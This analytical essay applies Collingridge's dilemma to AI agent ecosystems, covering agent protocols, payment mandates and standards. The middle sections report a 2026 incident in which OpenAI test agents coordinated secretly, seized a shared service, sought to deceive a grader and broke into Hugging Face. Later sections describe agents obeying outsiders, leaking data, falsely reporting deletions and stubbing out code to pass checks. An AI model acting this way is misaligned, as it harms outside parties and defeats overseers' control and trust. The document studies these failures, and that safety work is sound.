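Anyone with the matching public key can check that the shopper's device signed this particular cart. If somebody later changes the price, the signature no longer matches.

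When the shopper will be absent, they sign an Intent Mandate beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. This is weaker evidence of consent to the actual purchase. If someone authorizes an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $200, and it buys two seats behind a pillar for $199, the mandate proves that the shopper set the limit and the agent kept to it, but not that the shopper would have accepted those seats. Somebody still has to decide who pays for the mistake.

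Banks and merchants would probably use the mandates to handle such disputes. Banks would keep them as evidence, train fraud detection on their contents, and write contracts that assign losses according to which mandate the shopper had signed. If Intent Mandates then proved too vague, the contracts, fraud checks and dispute procedures would have to change along with the file format, and they would be harder to change. That difficulty is entrenchment in Collingridge's sense.

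A payment also involves more parties than an ordinary A2A task. Suppose 80% each of shopping agents, merchants, payment processors and banks have adopted a new kind of mandate, independently of one another. All four parties to a purchase would support it in only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of cases. At the same adoption rate, two agents exchanging a task would both support a new version in 64%. The old mandates would therefore have to stay in use long after most companies had adopted the new ones.

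Payment standards have one advantage over A2A and IPv6, because card networks can penalise companies that are slow to adopt them. In October 2015 the main US networks began to charge the cost of counterfeit-card fraud to whichever side, the shop or the bank, had not adopted chip cards. The change was still slow. Visa had announced the plan in 2011, and the rule did not apply to petrol pumps, which were expensive to replace, until April 2021.

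### NIST's initiative

The US government began a coordinated effort on agent standards after companies had released the main protocols. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its initiative on 17 February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The agency planned to help industry develop standards, maintain US leadership in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols, and fund and conduct research on agent security and identity. NIST feared that without reliable agents that could work together, the market would fragment and adoption would stall.

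NIST began with two consultations, neither of which set requirements. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page (2026) lists deadlines of 9 March for comments on agent security and 2 April for comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorization. Companies had until 20 March to register interest in listening sessions, planned to start in April, on barriers to adoption in particular industries. NIST promised research and guidelines in the following months, but its guidelines are voluntary, so it cannot order A2A's maintainers to define what an approval covers.

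A2A's developers froze version 1.0 on 12 March, three weeks before NIST stopped taking comments on authorization. The consultation can still influence extensions to A2A, which is easier because the protocol leaves authority undefined. But NIST was trying to speed up adoption while it was still collecting views on how agents should prove their authority. If it speeds up adoption before it has an answer, more companies will have to change their systems later.

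### Agreeing early or late

A common standard makes it easier to change suppliers. Axios reports that A2A's backers expect companies to choose agents by cost or performance instead of by which ones they can connect. Without a standard, 20 companies that all deal with one another need a separate connection for each pair, or 190 in total (20 × 19 ÷ 2). With a standard, each company builds one interface, so repairing a shared flaw takes 20 changes instead of 190, and monitoring software can read every exchange in the same format.

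A shared standard is harder to abandon than any single connection. Two companies with a private link can redesign it whenever they both agree, but a breaking change to a shared protocol affects all 20 companies using it. The Linux Foundation promotes A2A as a way to reduce dependence on individual suppliers. It can do that while making everyone more dependent on A2A itself, and mistakes in the protocol harder to correct.

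Agreeing on a standard later lets companies try several methods and compare them. But customers may adopt each method in the meantime and then have to switch. ACP's merger with A2A was easy partly because neither protocol had many customers.

Whether companies should agree now or wait depends on the speed of adoption, as another set of invented numbers shows. Suppose they could agree today on how to record an approval, at a cost of 1, but have a 60% chance of choosing badly and paying 10 to start again. The expected cost is 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7. If they wait a year, experience cuts the chance of a bad choice to 30%, but the cost of agreeing rises to *c* because they will have private systems to replace. The expected cost is then *c* + 3, so waiting is better if *c* is below 4. They should wait if adoption is slow and *c* is 2, but agree now if adoption is fast and *c* is 6.

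This assumes that people learn something during the year. If hardly anyone uses approvals between companies, the chance of a bad choice stays at 60% and waiting costs *c* + 6, which is worse than agreeing today whenever *c* is above 1. Harm during the delay would strengthen the case for acting early.

Companies can avoid part of the choice by reusing older standards. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, applies existing methods of logging in and granting permissions to agents. Engineers already know many of these methods' weaknesses, so a bad choice should be less likely. But the methods do not by themselves tie a permission to the purpose of a particular task, and this part of A2A's gap seems the most specific to agents.

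### How far companies depend on these standards

Announcements make A2A look more established than the evidence of its use supports. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations* claimed more than 150 supporting organisations, while Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) claimed over 100 technology companies, about the same number the Linux Foundation had reported in June 2025. Google may have been counting only technology companies, or repeating an old figure. The organisations counted as supporters in either announcement do not necessarily run A2A agents.

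| Evidence | What its promoters report | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | More than 150 organisations | Public backing |
| Contributors | 1,289 contributors, 262 organisations | Work on the project |
| GitHub stars | About 25,000 | Developers' interest |
| Cloud services | Support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon | Availability to customers |
| Products | Huawei's phone assistant, Tencent's WeChat | Integration, without numbers of users or tasks |

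The contributor figures come from the Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page, which also lists 6,198 stars, down 70% on the previous year. Since Ghumare gives a total of roughly 25,000, 6,198 is probably the number A2A gained over the past year. Interest often falls after a launch, and developers can use a protocol without starring it, so the drop does not show that use has declined.

The best evidence that companies depend on A2A comes from Huawei. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so that people can send messages and make calls through them. The foundation also claims that A2A is used in finance and supply chains, but gives no count of tasks for any of these. Some systems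 also appear to use an older version of A2A. In August 2026, Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation still described version 0.3, five months after the stable release.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly enough for people to learn from its mistakes. They say adoption takes longer than inventing methods or developing products because organisations have to change how they work, and that safety checks slow it further in risky fields. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades. If this applies to agents, companies have time to correct A2A and AP2 before much depends on them.

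The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Reid and colleagues found that firms rarely coordinated several agents, but consumers' use of OpenClaw and the rapid growth in MCP downloads point the other way. The O'Reilly commentary argues that easy connections remove a useful delay, because companies used to discuss who was responsible for a system while engineers built the link to it. This is plausible, but the commentary offers no data, and it treats ACP as a separate protocol although IBM had merged it into A2A.

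Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how much people use AI, but the difficulty of changing a standard depends on how many systems contain it. A phone maker can install A2A on millions of devices before most of their owners have tried it. The installed base then grows quickly while experience grows slowly, and in the calculation, waiting gains nothing in this case. Huawei can make a change easier by updating its own phones, but all app developers whose agents connect to Celia would have to update their agents too.

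Google, Microsoft and Amazon host A2A agents for their customers, so they could settle much of this dispute by publishing how many tasks pass between different companies' agents each month and which version of A2A those agents use. Standards bodies could then judge how much experience there is to learn from and how many systems a correction would break.

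## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and late discovery of agent interaction

A company may not know how much its agents communicate even when it runs all of them itself. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. OpenAI had meant each agent in its tests to work alone, but roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

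OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, both published detailed accounts on 26 August. OpenAI's is a technical report. METR's, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research.

### From the first message to the published reports

The first known message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet by a route that OpenAI had not approved. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

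On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, and saw that the agents were leaving messages for one another. They advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the shared service, and investigators found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

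| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message | 0 |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices messages and internet access | 14 |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and let the test continue | 46 |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents control the shared service | 54 |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board | 57 |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 60 |
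| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 65 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its agents | 69 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 106 |

Most of the delay came before the attack. OpenAI then took another nine days to discover its part in the attack, the last four of them after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored and reported them to Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports Hugging Face's reply that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack.

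OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, 85 days after the first message.

### How the group grew

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible exercise posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. ExploitGym's creators accidentally included many exercises that nobody can solve in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board were among these 198.

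The agents soon worked out the secret strings that counted as correct answers. But they expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR found that this search led to the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because agents hoped to learn there how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The attack gained the agents nothing, because they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

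The agents' motive is still somewhat uncertain. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to the exercises, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as searching for solutions. METR used an AI model to classify the main aim of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30% were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely.

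### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Several parts of the incident had precedents. AI researchers have known for at least a decade that models find unintended ways to score well on a task. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40% of its target programs were impossible to attack as instructed. Agents had also used login tokens exposed online to access Hugging Face. On 13 May, one agent used a token to search the site for a missing file, and on 26 May others used tokens to write to the site. This was the same kind of behavior as the July attack, although OpenAI found no evidence that it led to the attack.

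The group's size and organisation were much harder to foresee. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a collective of automated agents carrying out an unauthorized attack. One of METR's investigators called it "absolutely wild" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

The case still gives only limited support to the prediction horn. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were communicating and could have paused one test with little loss. In the worked decision, a remedy with so little downside is worth using even if harm is unlikely. But the staff had no reason to think the messages mattered. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response in early July were unaware of the message board's existence and significance, although one of its teams had seen the activity in May. The companies that sold the additive in leaded petrol controlled the research, whereas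 at OpenAI the evidence was already inside the company but did not reach the people who needed it.

### Why erasing the messages was not enough

OpenAI's repair in early July removed the messages but not the agents' tendency to send them. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release. During part of this model's training, agents could use the first message board, and the training rewarded some of the unauthorized communication. OpenAI later found that serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during one training run. Two days after the rebuild, agents running this model found a new way to leave messages.

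This resembles entrenchment, except that the model itself had adjusted to the flaw. Closing the channel might have been enough in mid-May, but by July OpenAI also had to withdraw the model.

### What OpenAI changed, and the cost of its pauses

OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after a new alert on 19 July. Over the following day, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They also had to rebuild a group of machines. By 23 July, they reported that they had shut down every use of the experimental model and its close relatives, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

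OpenAI has since isolated its tests more tightly. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that automated monitors must now read the written reasoning of the company's more capable models whenever those models use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the staff who investigated on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the activity continue, if someone had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

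OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitors using behavior from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different one. Earlier detection will also help only if people act on it, and a day's warning is much shorter than the two weeks that staff had after the June alert.

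The main pause was in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI says its safety work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. It was also preparing safeguards for Astra, a more capable model, so the incident may not account for all of the delay. One public figure for the investigation's cost is METR's estimate that it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models in six days, which OpenAI provided free.

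### If many firms had run the agents

OpenAI could stop these agents because it ran all of them, the tests and the shared service. It could also withdraw the experimental model without cutting off any customers. But about 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using and which was still publicly available when METR reported in August. OpenAI points out that its products have safeguards that it had switched off or reduced for the tests. It found that the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is a reasonable case for keeping GPT-5.6 Sol available, but withdrawing it would also have cost OpenAI far more than withdrawing the experimental model.

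If ten firms had run the agents, each would have seen only its own part of the activity, and Hugging Face would have had to work out whom to contact. If each firm independently had a 90% chance of stopping its agents within a day, the chance of all ten succeeding would be only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Any agents still running could have used what the stopped agents had left behind. Something similar happened inside OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running a different model used material from the earlier activity to regain administrator access.

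OpenAI let the agents continue in June even though only a test was at stake. The decision to stop them would have been harder if they had been handling customers' orders or payments, because stopping them would have interrupted work that people had paid for. A firm would have wanted stronger evidence before doing that.

### A group effect or an ordinary failure

Much of the commentary treats the incident as a familiar kind of failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the alerts that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. The evidence for this view is strong. Agents that were supposed to be isolated shared one service that did not keep them apart. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but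 it did not run them on these tests. Two earlier checks, in May and June, had found the agents communicating.

METR's evidence shows why the consequences were so large. Agents that had nearly used up their allotted computing ran experiments likely to ruin their own exercises so that others could learn from the results. A lone agent would have had no other agent to pass the results to. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many had noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part.

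Running many agents would have raised the chance of a break-in even if they had not communicated. If each agent had a 0.1% chance of finding a way into Hugging Face, 1,200 isolated agents would have had about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). Communication let the other agents use what one had found. METR acknowledges that it is hard to judge how much more the group achieved than single agents could have. The agents never found a general way to deceive the grader, and some of their coordination may have been a distraction.

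Ordinary failures best explain why OpenAI did not prevent the attack, and interaction between the agents explains how it grew so quickly after 8 July. Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack, but operators in an open ecosystem cannot rely on isolation because their agents have to communicate to be useful.

### How far a test can stand for an ecosystem

The test conditions were extreme. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, assigned hacking exercises, and given some agents far more computing power than its customers can buy. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on one model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents were also all trying to pass the same test, so they had good reason to share discoveries, while agents representing rival companies would often have reasons not to. But OpenAI's agents attacked a real outside company, Hugging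 Face, and METR mentions reports of similar message boards in incidents involving other developers' agents.

METR's investigation was independent, but OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July and could remove confidential information from the published report. The account of the May warnings and the June decision to continue therefore comes from OpenAI alone. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed fuller investigations that would examine whether particular training runs had caused such behavior and whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause.

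There was so much material that METR also had to use copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the agents' records. METR found errors in these copies' reviews and thought the reviews might have been too charitable to the agents.

Nobody could rerun the events with a smaller group of agents to see what changed, because OpenAI had cut off access to the experimental model. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but measuring the effect of group size will now require planned experiments with other models.

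## Experiments with groups of agents before deployment

Researchers can also run hundreds of agents together in a laboratory and watch how they behave before companies deploy them widely. Nobody in 1908 could build a city full of cars to see what they did to the air. If such experiments reveal harms while agent ecosystems are still small, the dilemma's prediction problem is less severe for agents than it was for cars.

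### How a group acquired a bias

The naming game in which Flint and colleagues varied the size of the group builds on an earlier experiment with groups of 24 agents. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The journal *Science Advances* published the work in 2025. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and each interaction had four steps:

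1. The program picked two agents at random and showed each a list of ten letters, in a new random order every time.
2. Each agent also saw a record of its last five interactions, with its own choices, its partners' choices and the points it had received.
3. Both agents chose a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points. If they differed, each lost 50.

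The instructions described a game with one partner and did not mention a group. Groups of every model still settled on a single letter, and three of the four models took about 15 rounds of play across the group. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement.

The groups settled on some letters much more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. A single agent with an empty memory chose each about half the time. But all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents settled on M, as did all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 and 36 of the 40 groups of Llama 2. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because its groups settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

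The bias came from how agents responded to their own history. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always repeated a first choice that had succeeded and switched after one that had failed, whichever letter it was. After two failures, they favored M. An agent that had chosen M when its partner chose Q, then Q when its partner chose M, picked M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it picked Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56% of the time overall. Agents that chose M then matched their partners more often, so M spread.

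A developer who tested one agent with an empty memory would miss this. Giving a single agent invented memories could reveal it, but the number of cases grows quickly. With two letters, each remembered interaction has four possible results, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible memories of five interactions. The developer would also need to know how often each memory occurs in a group. In their second interaction, Llama 3.1 agents chose Q slightly more often than M, a difference small enough to be chance, yet their groups always ended up with M. Agents that exchange ordinary messages have too many possible memories to test them all.

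### Overturning a settled choice

Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups in which every agent remembered only one letter and added committed agents that always chose the other. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that would make the whole group switch to that letter.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
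| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Earlier experiments with people found this threshold to be about a quarter of the group. Among the Llama models it depended heavily on which letter the group was using, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even without any committed agents. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from ten runs per case, and only three for Llama 3.

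The convention was entrenched only in the agents' behaviour. Each agent kept using the letter the group had settled on because its partners did, and an agent that changed alone would have lost points. Companies deciding whether to adopt a new internet protocol faced a similar incentive, but the agents' convention has no specification that a committee could revise.

Erasing the agents' memories would probably not help either. A Llama 3.1 group that had settled on M would start again from the same position as the 40 groups that all reached M. Even if committed agents pushed the group to Q, it would probably return to M once they left. An operator who ran every agent could add the preferred letter to the agents' instructions, but nobody can do that in an open ecosystem.

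A convention about which letter to use is also easier to change than most real conventions, because nobody profits from keeping it. If agents had settled on a way of sharing fees that favoured large companies, those companies could pay for committed agents to defend it.

### Repeating the naming game with newer models

Critics suggested that the models might be reproducing naming-game experiments from their training text. Flint Ashery and colleagues had reworded the instructions and replaced the letters with random strings to guard against this, and the groups still developed biases. But a model might still recognise the game under new wording.

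*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) included the naming game and the test with committed agents in a larger study of twelve open-weight models. The groups again had 24 agents, ten names and memories of five interactions. At first they seemed to agree without real negotiation, because all the agents saw the names in the same order and favoured the same ones. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names from the start, so this problem does not explain their results.

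Small changes in presentation could matter a great deal. In one model, writing an agent's description as a table instead of a sentence stopped conventions from forming. Bin Tareaf rates the formation of conventions as the study's only robust finding and everything else, including the tipping points, as exploratory. All twelve models ran on one consumer graphics card, so they were probably much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

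### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. The businesses were invented Mexican restaurants and contractors. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open-weight models.

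A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked some of them about prices and amenities, received offers and paid for one. An order counted as a success only if it met every requirement. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $12 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. A successful order was worth twice the average price, or $24, so a customer who paid $11 for the right meal gained $13. A customer who paid $10 for the same meal at a restaurant without outdoor seating lost $10.

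When the search tool returned the three businesses that best matched a request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. With a more realistic search, the commercial models still did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items.

Longer lists of search results made customers worse off. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at other settings. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not lead to better purchases.

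Every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting the first of three 60 to 100% of the time and usually ignoring the third. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would start to compete on speed of reply instead of price or quality.

Suppose three equally good businesses each quote a random price between $10 and $14. On average, a customer who compares all three pays $11, while one who takes the first offer pays $12. If every customer takes the first offer, a business gains no sales by cutting its price.

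The race for speed is still a prediction, because the simulated businesses did not learn from earlier sales. The agents' preference for early offers, which would drive the race, is a flaw in each one, so a developer could find it by showing a single agent several offers in turn. The flaw may also be easy to correct at this stage. The leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of a search list, so a marketplace might remove much of the bias by holding offers briefly and delivering them together.

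The models differed much more in how well they resisted dishonest businesses. False claims and hidden instructions in a business's description had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two of the open-weight models often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when its description contained hidden instructions.

The declines above came from giving each agent a longer list in a market of fixed size. Although Bansal and colleagues conclude that performance falls sharply with scale, these results are poor evidence of how a market of 100,000 agents would differ from one of 400.

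### Six agents with real tools

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, used real tools and let people interact with the agents freely. Six agents ran on the OpenClaw framework, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a lasting memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. They could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave, and found at least ten serious security breaches. The failures were of several kinds:

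- Agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners. One gave an outsider a list of 124 emails.
- They revealed private information, including bank and medical details.
- They took drastic steps over small problems. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret.
- They reported success when they had failed. The same agent claimed to have deleted the secret, but the email was still on the server.
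- They wasted resources. Two agents kept up a conversation for at least nine days, and both also started programs that had no stopping point.
- They accepted false claims about who was giving them orders.

Some failures involved more than one agent. In one case, an outsider tampered with an agent's rules, and the agent shared them with another agent unprompted. In another, two agents correctly judged a message to be fraudulent, but both had checked by asking the account whose security was in doubt, so their agreement made them more confident without adding evidence.

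Contact between agents sometimes helped, too. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked suspicious, and the two agreed to be more careful. Agents also refused to forge emails, alter stored messages or pass harmful instructions on to other agents.

Nobody can calculate failure rates from this study, because Shapira and colleagues did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They wanted to show that the failures exist, which requires only one example. People started most of the agents' actions, partly because the scheduling features often broke, so the study tested how agents respond to people more than how they behave when left to deal with each other.

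Ruling out a failure takes far more evidence than finding one. An agent that fails on average once in every 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If companies used it for a million tasks a day, it would fail about 1,000 times daily.

The study is more useful for separating easy repairs from hard ones. The agent that disabled its email program had no tool for deleting a single message, which a developer could easily add. Making a language model reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from other text is much harder, because the model processes both the same way. Shapira and colleagues think such problems may require a different design, which would be easier to adopt before many companies depend on the present one.

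### From the laboratory to an open ecosystem

An experiment supports a forecast only if the deployed system resembles the one tested, and the models inside agents change quickly. In the naming game, the share of committed agents needed to replace M was 67% with Llama 2, 13% with Llama 3 and 42% with Llama 3.1. Nobody could have predicted the third figure from the first two. The Llama 3 groups were larger and their agents had shorter memories, which may explain part of the difference.

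Agents' incentives can also differ between experiments and deployment. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes another simulated market, in which every agent is told that it owes the others no loyalty and should maximise its own gain. A company's deployed agent may have to balance its customer's wishes against the company's profits and the law. Across several games, Bin Tareaf found that altering what agents were told, or other parts of the set-up such as group size, changed their behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information differently did so in 8 of 71. In one case, swapping the order of two options lowered a model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points.

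The experiments also differ in which agents can interact. In the original naming game, any agent could meet any other. The follow-up *Indirect tipping* (2026) keeps this arrangement, with copies of one model in each group. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) instead gives each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) examines much larger networks. Querying a live model at every step was impractical, so the study reused response probabilities that Flint and colleagues had recorded from four models.

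A simulation also contains only the interactions its designers allowed. Agents in Magentic Marketplace could search, send messages, make offers, pay and receive replies. They could not request a refund, so the experiment could not test how they would handle a refund dispute. A fixed list of actions would also have excluded the improvised message board in the July 2026 incident. Shapira and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using real tools, but other researchers cannot repeat their experiment exactly.

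*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes simulations with language models as an emerging but still unreliable method. It instead uses simple agents with explicit rules, which lets researchers remove one rule at a time and see what changes. This makes causes easier to identify, but the agents can't behave in ways their rules leave out.

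### Looking for kinds of failure

These objections apply most strongly to precise forecasts. Experiments can still be useful even if they reveal only kinds of failure. A developer who knows that agents favour the first offer can guard against this bias without knowing when it would harm a real market or how much money customers would lose.

Some evidence suggests that the kinds of behaviour are more stable than the measurements. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a study of agents arranged on a grid, in which rewording the instructions changed the measurements but left the group's overall behaviour much the same. Bin Tareaf's ratings fit this pattern, since the formation of conventions held up better than the tipping points. Five months before the July incident, *Agents of Chaos* also documented agents passing on unsafe practices, although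 nothing in it suggested that hundreds of agents would join an attack.

Knowing the class of failure may not show a developer which fix to choose. If agents can spread unsafe practices, for example, a developer might restrict their messages, filter them or train the agents to distrust one another. Experiments can also help with this choice, because researchers can run the same simulated market with and without a proposed rule. In the worked decision, the maintainers waited when they had only a 40% chance of choosing the right fix. If experiments raised that chance to 60%, the figure for acting early would rise from 0.88 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 22 = 1.32. This is above 1, so they should act early.

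Experiments therefore reduce the ignorance that concerned Collingridge by revealing possible harms that nobody had thought of, but they cannot show how many remain undiscovered. Developers also need to repeat them when models change. This can be cheap for small models, as Bin Tareaf's whole study took 9,115 runs on one graphics card. Tests with the leading commercial models would cost much more, and a developer may not know when another company's agent has a new model and needs retesting.

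## Agents that rewrite software and translate between protocols

Agents may ease the dilemma's control problem, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is widely used, by doing much of the work that makes late change expensive. If they can rewrite a large program in days, or connect two systems that nobody designed to work together, people can wait for evidence of harm and still correct a technology cheaply. This is the strongest reason to expect agent ecosystems to be easier to correct than petrol engines or internet addresses were.

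In May 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who said that programming languages used to lock projects in but increasingly do not. He was commenting on Bun, a program of more than half a million lines that agents had just translated from Zig into Rust.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for building and testing them. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code, its coding agent.

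Zig programmers have to specify when a program should release each piece of memory. Bun's developers sometimes forgot to do this or released the same memory twice, which caused leaks and crashes. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

Sumner knew the problem and the remedy, but the change would have taken too much work by hand, as the control horn of the dilemma predicts. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating the 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for new features or security fixes. Without agents, he would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time.

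Sumner works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so he is reporting on his own project and his employer's product. By his account, the work went like this:

1. He spent about three hours with the model writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, and then all 1,448.
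3. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the first agent's reasoning and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.
4. Agents fixed about 16,000 errors that the compiler reported.
5. Agents fixed failures in Bun's test suite until every test passed on all six supported platforms.

The work took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are repeating cycles of writing, reviewing and correcting. Up to 64 agents worked at once, while Sumner watched the output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began disrupting each other's unfinished work with commands that affected every file in a shared copy of the code. Later, some removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner banned the commands and told the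 reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long justification.

The test suite made the project possible. It was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite ran more than 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks.

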